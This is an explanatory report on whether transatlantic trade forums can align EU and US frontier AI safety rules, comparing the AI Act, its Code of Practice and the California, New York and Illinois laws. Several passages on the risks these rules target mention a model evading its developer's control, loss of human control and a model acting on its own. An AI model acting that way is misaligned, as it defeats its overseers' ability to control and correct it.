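# Can Transatlantic Trade Forums Coordinate Safety Rules for Frontier AI?

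## What transatlantic trade forums are and what coordinating safety rules would mean

A transatlantic trade forum is a standing body or negotiation in which European Union and United States trade and economic officials meet. The two sides have long used these forums to lower tariffs and to spare companies the cost of meeting two sets of product rules. Since 2021 they have also used them to discuss artificial intelligence. People disagree about whether the forums could also align the two sides' safety requirements for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time.

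The dispute matters because the leading Western developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are mostly American and sell in both markets. In Europe they are subject to the EU's 2024 AI Act, and in the US mainly to state laws such as California's and New York's. One event can therefore prompt questions from regulators on both sides of the Atlantic. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, which of them affected the EU, and what the companies have since changed in their risk assessment and security. American authorities also have reasons to want these facts. If each side sets its own format and deadline, the developer has to do some of the work twice. The more serious risk is that one regulator knows of a danger and the other does not.

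### The forums and the people in them

President George W. Bush and the EU's leaders created the Transatlantic Economic Council in April 2007 to speed up the removal of regulatory differences that hamper trade. Under the White House's *Framework for Advancing Transatlantic Economic Integration* (2007), a US Cabinet-level official and a European Commissioner were to co-chair the council and convene it at least once a year.

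The Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP) was a far larger project, intended as a full trade treaty. Negotiators began in July 2013 and held 15 rounds, the last in October 2016, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *What is the current situation with regard to the TTIP?*, but they never finished the treaty. In 2019 the EU's governments declared the old negotiating mandate obsolete. International Trade Compliance Update, a trade-law bulletin, reported that they authorised much narrower talks instead, including some on making it easier for companies to prove that a product meets both sides' technical requirements.

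President Joe Biden and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen launched the Trade and Technology Council in June 2021. *The Fifth Ministerial of the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, presents it as an attempt to repair relations after the first Trump administration, with no ambition to revive the TTIP trade talks. Its ministers met six times, from Pittsburgh in September 2021 to Leuven in April 2024. After Donald Trump returned to office, the Polish Institute of International Affairs doubted in *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* (2025) that the Council would remain as important.

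Talks since then have had a different focus. In August 2025 the two sides published a trade framework. The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025) deals mostly with tariffs and mentions AI only in a plan for Europe to buy American chips. Talks have continued. The Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)* (2026) records that Europe's trade ministers reviewed relations with the United States on 30 November 2026 and that the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, joined them by video.

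Pax Silica is a newer and wider grouping, an American-led alliance meant to secure the supply chains behind AI, from chips to equipment. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, relayed Western press reports that the EU had joined in June 2026 and that the Commission regarded the founding declaration as political and not legally binding.

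The officials who lead these forums are senior, but they come from a narrow part of government. The State Department's *Second Meeting of the Transatlantic Economic Council* (2008) describes the 2007 body as made up of US Cabinet members and European Commissioners. The Trade and Technology Council had five chairs: the US Secretaries of State and Commerce, the US Trade Representative and two executive vice-presidents of the Commission. Ten groups of officials worked under them on subjects from export controls to technology standards, and the standards group was one of those that handled AI. None of the chairs came from the US Congress, the European Parliament or the American states, which have written most of the law at issue.

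Such meetings normally produce political statements. The leaders who founded the 2007 Council called their text "shared understandings". In the White House's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Inaugural Joint Statement* (2021), the two sides agreed to cooperate "without prejudice to the regulatory autonomy" of either. The German Marshall Fund's *Trade Explainer* (2025) notes that the 2025 framework also has no binding legal force. TTIP would have been the exception, because it was meant to be a binding treaty.

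A statement can still lead to law if someone with the power to legislate acts on it. Trump signed an executive order to carry out American parts of the 2025 framework about two weeks after its publication. The European tariff cuts needed a regulation. The European Parliament froze its approval in January 2026 in protest at Trump's demand for Greenland, and passed the regulation only in June, ten months after the framework was published.

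### Degrees of coordination

"Coordinating rules" can mean anything from a phone call between regulators to a single law for both markets. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that studies public policy, sorts the forms of coordination into 11 categories. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, summarises them as a range from integration down to informal exchange. Six degrees of coordination are enough for discussing frontier AI, and the example of an electric kettle shows how they differ.

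Suppose a company in Ohio makes kettles and wants to sell them in Europe. Plugs and voltage aside, the US and Europe each have one safety rule, a limit on how hot the handle may get, but the limits and the tests for them differ. Without coordination, the company has to study two rules, pay for two tests and perhaps build two handles.

The weakest degree is *exchange of information*. Regulators tell each other what they plan and what they find, so that when a kettle catches fire in Lyon, the American authority hears of it. The company's duties stay the same, though a recall may come sooner. The 2007 framework included a plan to exchange information on how each side checks the safety of electrical equipment. According to APEC, the forum of Pacific economies, such informal cooperation costs little, builds trust for something deeper, and is easy for either party to leave. That ease of leaving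 is also its weakness, since a new government can withdraw.

With *shared terms*, both sides also mean the same thing by "handle", "normal use" and "burn". The company still has to meet two rules, but it can compare them line by line and keep one set of records. Agreeing on terms is not trivial. When Washington proposed in November 2026 to turn Pax Silica into a broader economic security pact, European governments objected to vague definitions, the American terminology on superintelligence and the risk to their regulatory autonomy, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026).

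*Common technical standards* are shared documents, usually voluntary, in which experts set out how to build or measure something. If both sides rely on the same standard, the company can heat the kettle once, measure its temperature where and when the standard specifies, and get a figure that both authorities understand, though one of them may still think it too high.

Under *mutual recognition*, each side keeps its own rule but accepts the other's tests, inspections or approvals. For example, a laboratory in Ohio could test a kettle against the European limit on handle temperature, and European authorities would accept its certificate. The company wouldn't need a second laboratory, which would save a good deal of time, but the handle would still have to meet the European limit. Trade officials use the term *conformity assessment* for testing, inspection or certification that shows a product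 meets a rule. Under a 1998 agreement, approved American bodies can already do this for telecommunications equipment bound for Europe.

Under *equivalence*, one side formally finds that the other's rule, though different, protects people about as well, and accepts compliance with it as enough. The Ohio kettle can then go on sale in Europe without a second design. The authority that made the finding usually keeps the right to withdraw it, so the company's access depends on a foreign government's continuing judgment. Official texts do not always distinguish these terms. In the 2025 framework, for example, the two sides refer to "mutual recognition" of each other's car standards, which is closer to equivalence as defined here.

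The fullest form of coordination is *harmonisation*, where both sides adopt the same rule. The company then has one limit to meet, one test to pass and one handle to make. But neither government can change the limit alone without leaving the company with two limits to meet again.

As the Open Data Institute observes, deeper forms of regulatory cooperation do the most to reduce friction for companies but are the hardest to achieve, while discussion is easy and may change little. The OECD's 2013 stocktaking, *International Regulatory Co-operation*, found that governments had shifted from complete harmonisation towards more flexible options such as mutual recognition. It also found that governments choose among the options without clearly understanding their costs, their benefits or what makes them succeed. The OECD's *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?* says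 that cooperation has mostly followed "a path of least resistance".

### Frontier AI and the duties at issue

The models that count as "frontier AI" change as more capable ones are released. Legislators still need a threshold, and they usually base it on computing power, measured as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 set the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and California's 2025 law set it ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>. The laws therefore differ even in scope, since a model between the two thresholds could count as frontier AI in the EU but not in California.

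The safety rules in question are those that guard against severe harm, such as help with a biological weapon, a large cyberattack, or a model that acts outside its developer's control. They exclude the many other things that the AI Act regulates, such as the use of AI in hiring. Five kinds of duty recur:

- Risk assessment: the developer works out in advance how a model could contribute to severe harm, and how likely that is.
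- Testing: the developer, or someone it admits, tries the model on dangerous tasks to see what it can do.
- Security: the developer protects the model from theft, above all its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.
- Incident reports: the developer tells an authority when something has gone seriously wrong.
- Outside audit: an independent party checks whether the developer has done what it promised.

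Many developers publish a *safety framework* that describes how they assess severe risks and what they will do about them.

Each duty can have its own degree of coordination. Incident reports show the range.

| Degree | What a developer with a serious incident would face |
|---|---|
| Exchange of information | Two reports to two authorities, which then compare notes |
| Shared terms | Two reports, but the same event counts as an "incident" on both sides |
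| Common technical standards | One format and one severity scale for both reports |
| Mutual recognition | Each authority accepts the other's inspection of what went wrong, and applies its own rules to the findings |
| Equivalence | A report that satisfies one side's law satisfies the other's |
| Harmonisation | The same trigger, deadline and contents in both laws |

Mutual recognition is harder for frontier AI than for kettles. A kettle is finished when it leaves the factory, and any competent laboratory can repeat the test on its handle. A developer may keep changing a model after release, and most of the duties concern the company's conduct, such as whether it looked for the right dangers and acted on what it found. There is no agreed threshold for how much help with a pathogen is too much. Mutual recognition depends on trust in someone else's test, and several of these duties do not yet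 have a settled test. Security inspections and incident reports look easier to coordinate than judgments about risk.

### Four answers, and where they part

Supporters of the trade forums argue that officials on both sides already know each other there and that the companies at issue care about access to both markets. They add that on AI the Trade and Technology Council had got as far as briefings between regulators and a joint glossary, as USTR's *U.S-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024) records. Others would give the work to bodies with more expertise or more members, such as AI testing institutes, standards organisations, the G7 or the United Nations. Uuk, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has said Brussels is seeking global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

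Others would use trade talks to cut European rules, because they see obligations that fall mainly on American companies as a barrier to American trade. Some doubt that negotiation is necessary. They expect that companies will follow the stricter European rules everywhere because one way of working is cheaper than two, or that other governments will copy those rules. This is known as the Brussels effect.

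Part of the disagreement is over how different American and European rules are. Each side can easily accept the other's paperwork where their duties largely overlap, but where the duties differ in substance or enforcement, an agreement requires at least one side to change its law. Mutual recognition and equivalence also require trust. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust*, describes the two governments' positions on AI governance as slowly converging while each grows warier of working with the other.

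Past efforts in other fields are a second source of evidence. The EU and the United States have tried to bridge their differences on data privacy, chemicals and financial services, with very unequal results, and anyone who favours an agreement on AI has to explain which of these it would resemble. The strength of the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules to other markets without an agreement, matters to every side. If the effect is strong, an agreement adds little for safety, but the American case for cutting European rules grows stronger because those rules also shape products sold to Americans.

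Negotiators on both sides have limited authority. The US Trade Representative can offer a tariff rate that the President has the power to set, but cannot repeal a California or New York statute. The European Commission can negotiate for the EU, but it needs the agreement of the Parliament and the member governments to amend the AI Act.

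## What Europe and the United States require of frontier AI developers, and how deep the difference goes

On paper, the EU and the American states that have legislated on frontier AI place many of the same duties on the largest developers. Both require them to assess severe risks, write down how they will handle those risks, guard their models against theft and report serious incidents. The rules differ more in who decides whether a developer has done enough, and in what that authority can do if the developer falls short.

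### The AI Act's duties

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, under the scope clause in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

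*Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires every developer of such a model to keep technical documentation, provide information to the companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two requirements.

The frontier duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale, and significantly affects the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. As Steptoe explains, the law presumes systemic risk once training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

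Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* notes that the Commission can amend the criteria, including the threshold, through secondary legislation, and that a developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) relays an account in which the threshold was a compromise after the European Parliament and the Commission split between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup>. California later chose the higher number. The tenfold difference between the EU and California thresholds therefore looks more like a result of bargaining in Brussels than a considered disagreement about risk.

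*Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives a developer above the threshold four further duties. It must evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use. It must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". It must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The open-source exemption does not cover these models.

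### What the Code of Practice adds

These four duties take up less than a page, and the meaning of "adequate" is open to dispute. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out procedures for meeting them. The code is voluntary, but developers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until the EU has a formal technical standard. Those that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance to the Commission in another way. According to the Commission, most of the relevant companies have signed.

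The Code's safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk and contains ten commitments. A signatory first writes a safety framework that defines tiers of risk, usually by what a model can do, and lists the safeguards the company will have in place at each tier. For each new model, the company must always examine four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It tests the model, estimates the risk that remains after safeguards, and decides whether that risk is acceptable by the criteria in its framework. If it is not, the company has to add safeguards or hold the model back. The company reports all this to the AI Office, normally before release.

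Signatories also agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. Exceptions apply, for instance, when a model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or when the company has searched for a suitable evaluator and found none.

The Code replaces "without undue delay" with incident-reporting deadlines that depend on the type of incident. The first report is due within two days if a model is involved in serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach such as theft of the model's weights, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

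Signatories give the AI Office their full frameworks and model reports, but they only have to publish summaries, and only so far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### The simplification law of 2026

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act after complaints that it burdened business. Member governments gave their final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July.

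The law's main relief is more time for developers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. They now have until December 2027 to comply, or until August 2028 if their AI is part of a regulated product. The law also bans AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent.

The amending law leaves the threshold, the four frontier duties in Article 55 and the fines as legislators wrote them in 2024. In the chapter on general-purpose models, it replaces only the paragraph on how the Commission endorses codes of practice. The Commission can no longer give a code general validity through a formal legal act, and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. The European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble that such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity. Following the Code is therefore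 a recognised way for a company to show that it complies, but the AI Office can still find that it has broken the law.

If anything, the amendments tighten supervision of the large developers. The AI Office is now the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, so one authority will usually oversee both a company's chatbot and the model behind it. Although the amendments are part of the EU's deregulatory turn, they do little to bring its frontier rules closer to America's.

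### European enforcement since August 2026

The frontier duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now request information, demand access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August sets out the procedures, including how a company must open its model to inspection and how the Commission picks independent experts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

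Under *Article 101*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the company breaches its duties, ignores a request for information, gives a misleading answer or refuses access to its model. The company has a right to see the preliminary findings and reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or raise the fine.

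The European Commission says the AI Office's first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and that the office may use its formal powers if these are not sufficient.

The AI Office quickly took its first formal step by sending out requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, who advises companies on EU law, dates them to 24 August, but several news reports give 1 September. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia, and links the requests to hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told the news site Euractiv that the questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs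 d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

The figure of 30 probably overstates how many companies had to answer questions about catastrophic risks. *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, by Nemko Digital, a firm that sells compliance services, describes the copyright questions sent to more than 30 companies as separate from those about catastrophic risks. That would fit the law, since all general-purpose developers have copyright duties and far fewer have models above the systemic-risk threshold. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the incidents as the first test of the new powers. The Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November, though a request for information does not establish that a company broke the law.

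### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they test for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards they apply, how they secure the weights of unreleased models, and how they use outside assessors. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments.

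California's SB 53 covers a narrower set of harms than the EU's rules. It defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk of a single incident in which a model materially contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come about in one of several specified ways, including expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. SB 53 has no counterpart to the AI Act's protection of fundamental rights or the Code's commitment on manipulation.

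Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers also regularly send the office summaries of the risks they see in their internal use of frontier models.

SB 53 lets a developer write its own standard, but the developer must follow its framework once it has published it. The law sets no level of acceptable risk, and no state official approves a model before its release. A large developer that departs from its framework, or makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek.

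New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments brought it close to California's text, with the same revenue threshold. Its deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, 72 hours, is stricter than California's. The amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, reports that the state has opened registration for the companies the law covers.

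Illinois went further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the state's SB 315 as the first state law to do so. The governor signed it in July 2026. It takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Unlike a model evaluation, which tests what a model can do, an audit can check whether the company kept its promises. Neither California nor New York requires an outsider to check this.

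### Pledges and principles from Washington

The Trump administration has taken a different approach from these states. On 29 September 2026, executives from Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House pledge to keep their AI in check. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) notes that the pledge has no legal force, while in the EU the same companies risk fines of up to 3% of turnover. A company that breaks the pledge may be embarrassed, but the pact gives no authority the power to punish it.

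Four weeks earlier, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had launched the Carolina Principles at a meeting of G20 ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The principles urge governments not to create new rules or regulators for AI. According to Stan (2026), *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*, Kratsios argued at the meeting that policymakers need not treat each new technology as unprecedented. Governments would then have to rely mostly on existing law on fraud, product safety or computer crime.

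Neither document overrides the state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute. California's law remains in force, and New York is preparing to apply its own.

By contrast, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September that would set up a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). At that rate, a year-long violation could bring a penalty of about $91 million, far more than any state can now impose for a single violation.

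### The rules side by side

The Illinois law resembles the two American laws in the table, apart from its audit.

| | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or designation by the Commission | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Who is covered | Any developer that places such a model on the EU market, whatever its revenue | All developers of such models, with the main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
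| Published framework | Under the Code, the full text goes to the AI Office; a public summary where necessary | Yes | Yes |
| Outside assessment | Under the Code, independent evaluators test the model, with exceptions; the Commission can also appoint experts | No audit required; the developer describes how it uses outside assessors | No audit required |
| Incident deadline | Act: "without undue delay"; Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
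| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Some US state rules are stricter than the EU's. California requires developers to publish their frameworks, while the public in the EU may see only a summary. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than the EU Code's deadline for reporting a death. Illinois's audit requirement has no close equivalent in the EU.

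The American laws may also cover more of what a company does internally. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A developer that keeps its strongest model in-house for research could therefore have duties in California but none yet under the AI Act for that model.

The two sides differ most visibly in the fines they can impose. Europe could fine a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue up to $1.5 billion. California would have to prove 1,500 separate violations to fine it that much.

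A less visible but probably more important difference is that California requires a developer to describe its safeguards and follow them, while the EU requires it to mitigate systemic risk and lets the Commission judge the result inadequate. If a company openly states that it will release a model that gives a novice modest help with a pathogen, and then does so, SB 53 gives the attorney general little basis for action because the company did what it said. The AI Office could still object that the company accepted too much risk, and could demand changes or a recall.

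SB 53 leaves some limited room for coordination. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate federal incident-reporting rules that are equivalent to or stricter than the state's, and a developer can then comply with those instead. This option covers only US federal rules, so a report to the EU does not satisfy California's requirement.

### Precaution against cost-benefit analysis

Commentators often trace these differences to two philosophies of risk. In this account, Europeans follow the precautionary principle, so where a harm could be grave, officials act before the science is settled and companies have to show that their products are safe. Americans, by contrast, are said to wait for evidence, weigh a rule's costs against its benefits, and leave much of the rest to lawsuits after someone has been hurt. This account has some support. The EU's treaties name the precautionary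 principle as a basis for environmental policy, and since 1981 American presidents have required federal agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major rules.

Writers on AI draw the same contrast. Chun and colleagues set the "top-down, risk-based approach" of the AI Act against a more market-driven American one, and Euronews' *Laws, pledges or an iron grip?* (2026) calls the American, Chinese and European approaches "sharply different". If that is right, trade officials have a poor chance of coordinating the rules, because it is harder to compromise on the proper role of government than on a deadline.

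The best-known account of the split is *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), by the political scientist David Vogel. It gives less support to the idea of fixed regulatory philosophies than people who cite it sometimes suppose. Vogel compared European and American rules on health, safety and the environment over five decades. From about 1960 to 1990, the American rule was more often the stricter one, and the United States moved earlier against lead in petrol, for example. After 1990 the positions reversed, and the EU became stricter on hormones in beef, genetically modified food and chemicals.

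A deep cultural attitude to risk should not reverse within a generation. Vogel's explanation is political, based on how strongly the public demanded protection, what the officials in power wanted, and what standards of evidence they used to decide that a risk justified a rule. In Europe, a run of food scares in the 1990s pushed all three towards stricter rules. In the United States, partisan division made new statutes harder to pass.

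Vogel worked from prominent cases. This is a reasonable way to study politics, but it is risky for measuring an average because disputes become famous when the two sides disagree. The hundreds of hazards that Europe and America handle in much the same way get little attention.

James Hammitt, Jonathan Wiener and colleagues tried to get around this in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005). They compiled a list of 2,878 risks to health, safety and the environment, drew 100 at random, and judged which side regulated each one more strictly in each year from 1970 to 2004. They found no significant difference on average over the whole period, but some evidence of a modest shift towards greater European precaution after about 1990, in the direction Vogel describes. The trends varied considerably between risks, though, and the most common pattern was no change in the two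 sides' relative strictness.

The result is valuable but has limits. A hundred risks is a small sample, and the study weights them equally, so an obscure workplace hazard counts as much as climate change. The study compares how strict the rules were, not how vigorously inspectors enforced them, and its data stop in 2004.

The two works can both be right, because Vogel describes the risks that voters and ministers argue about, while Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues describe the typical risk. Frontier AI is clearly a risk people argue about, so an average over a hundred hazards, most of which draw little debate, does not tell us how far apart Europe and the United States will be on it. The study by Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues does undermine the argument that Europeans and Americans will differ on AI because they differ on risk in general.

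The state laws fit the standard contrast badly because SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 all set rules in advance. A large developer must have its framework in place, and could be penalized, even if no one has been hurt. Chun and colleagues were writing in 2024, before any of these laws existed. The strictest American proposal they discuss is SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans, outside audits and a means of shutting a model down. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Only his veto kept California from having a law that was in some respects tougher than the EU's, so it is hard to attribute the difference between American and European rules to a national philosophy.

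The federal government's statements about AI do match the stereotype. But the Carolina Principles express the views of one administration, which wrote none of the three state laws.

### Virkkunen's case that the gap is small

Virkkunen herself made the case for convergence at the same G20 meeting where Kratsios launched the Carolina Principles, telling Axios that in practice the two sides' differences are "not so big". Her explanation was that the EU regulates in advance, while in America protection often comes through court cases. She also said the states have hundreds of AI rules. Stan tests her claim against that week's news and gives an American example, an August settlement in which Meta agreed with 51 attorneys general to block teenagers from Instagram and Facebook overnight and limit them to two hours a day.

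That settlement supports Virkkunen's position on social media but does not help it much on frontier AI. Attorneys general could act against Meta because they had years of evidence about children who had already used its products. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, the first clear evidence might be an outbreak, which no settlement could undo. A lawsuit also requires a defendant and a harm that can be traced to them, and both may be hard to find when a model has acted on its own or a user has hidden what they were doing.

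The state laws are better evidence for her view than the court cases, since they impose many of the same tasks as the AI Act. But they aren't national law, and their authority over the leading developers depends on those companies doing business in the three states. Their maximum penalties are also small compared with the companies' revenues, and none of the three states gives an official the AI Office's power to seek a recall.

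Virkkunen has to defend the AI Act against American complaints that it burdens American companies, and claiming that the United States is heading the same way helps her do so. Kratsios has the opposite incentive, to present regulation as peculiar to Europe. The texts of the laws are a better guide than either official, and they support Virkkunen's claim far more on what developers must do than on the consequences of failing to do it.

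### Duties or enforcement

Negotiators need to know whether Europe and the United States differ mainly in the duties they impose or in how they enforce them. The best evidence would be the AI Office's first decision against a developer. The office might penalise a company for breaking its own framework, for example by skipping a required test. SB 53 also forbids this, so if California's attorney general did nothing about the same conduct, the difference would lie in enforcement. The office might instead find that a company had followed its framework but that the framework tolerated too much risk. No American state can make that finding under its present law, so the difference would lie in the duties.

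Incident reports could show sooner whether the duties have converged. From January 2027, a single event may require reports to regulators in the EU, California and New York. The duties have converged if a developer can send nearly the same document to all three, but not if EU regulators keep returning it with questions about harms that the state laws do not cover, such as damage to fundamental rights. The Illinois audits will offer another check from 2028, when the AI Office can decide whether an American auditor's report covers what the Office itself would have asked.

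## The case for trade forums: the record of the Trade and Technology Council

The Trade and Technology Council was active while Europe was writing its AI law. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, five months before the Council's first ministerial meeting. The European Parliament approved the text in March 2024 (Brookings, *Regulating general-purpose AI*), a month before the Council's last one. No other transatlantic trade forum has had such a good opportunity to align AI rules, so its record is the best available test of whether trade forums can.

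### What supporters say a trade forum offers

Supporters point first to the authority of the officials who attend. Gina Raimondo, then US Secretary of Commerce, oversaw the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency that housed the AI Safety Institute. If she and her European counterparts agreed on a joint test, she could tell her staff to start work on it. At the April 2024 meeting in Leuven, according to the research-policy news service Science|Business, Secretary of State Antony Blinken said that the two sides account for almost half of world GDP, which gives weight to any position they share. Raimondo called the change in their cooperation over three years "nearly night and day".

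Another argument for trade forums is that they let governments coordinate before their rules are fixed in law. In the White House text of the 2021 Pittsburgh statement, the two governments acknowledged that rules for new technologies can create trade barriers that are hard to remove later. It should be easier to agree on what counts as an AI incident before a legislature defines the term than to ask that legislature to amend its law. *The U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council's Joint AI Roadmap Provides Practical Steps*, written by Omaar for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, makes a modest version of this case. It argues that a shared understanding of key terms would be enough to make the two sets of rules interoperable, so that a company could reuse much of its work for one when complying with the other. Omaar did not expect the Council to harmonise regulation.

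Trade ministers can also bargain across subjects, at least in principle. An AI regulator has little to offer a foreign counterpart except cooperation on AI, while a trade minister could offer concessions on steel tariffs in return for concessions on AI testing. In an early-2024 assessment for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington, Bill Echikson and Dimitar Lilkov explain that the Council's ten working groups were supposed to keep a disagreement in one group from spreading to the others. This separation protected the AI experts from the dispute over American subsidies for electric cars, but it also made bargaining across subjects harder. The assessment draws on official documents and more than a dozen interviews, and it mentions no such bargain involving AI.

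### From Pittsburgh to the 2022 roadmap

The Council's AI work did not change any developer's legal duties in the United States or the EU. Ministers had ruled that out in Pittsburgh when they promised to respect each other's regulatory autonomy. It is fairer to judge the work by whether it made the rules easier to align later.

In the Pittsburgh statement's annex on AI, the Americans noted the proposed AI Act, and the Europeans noted the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that NIST was drafting. Both sides opposed social scoring that violates people's rights. They promised to discuss ways of measuring whether an AI system is trustworthy, for instance how accurate or biased it is, and to carry out a joint study of AI's effects on the workforce. *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance* (Jeanmaire, 2023) reports that they published the workforce study at a meeting in December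 2022. At the same meeting, ministers released a longer plan that developed from the promise about measurement.

That plan, the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022), has three lines of work:

- Terms: experts would compare how each side uses words such as "risk" and "harm", and develop a shared understanding of them.
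- Standards and tools: the two sides would work together in international standards bodies and build a public repository of metrics and methods for measuring trustworthiness.
- Monitoring: they would keep a tracker of existing and emerging risks, based partly on data about AI incidents, and develop compatible tests.

The third line of work comes closest to the frontier duties. A working tracker would have required officials to agree on what an incident is and how to classify it, and regulators could have used that agreement to design their reporting rules. But the roadmap's short-term goals were mostly preparatory, such as setting up three expert groups and choosing a methodology. The roadmap left the repository's contents and the joint benchmarks to the long term and gave no dates.

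Officials deliberately kept the plan non-binding. The roadmap specifies that the repository "does not constrain or prejudge" either side's regulation. The Council of the EU's *Draft EU-US Joint Statement of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council* (2022) shows that Europe's governments received it under their procedure for non-binding instruments. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholder Event on the EU-U.S. TTC Joint Roadmap for Trustworthy AI* (2023), officials said at a public event that the Trade and Technology Council "will not produce standards". International standards bodies would do that, and the two governments would try to coordinate their requests to those bodies.

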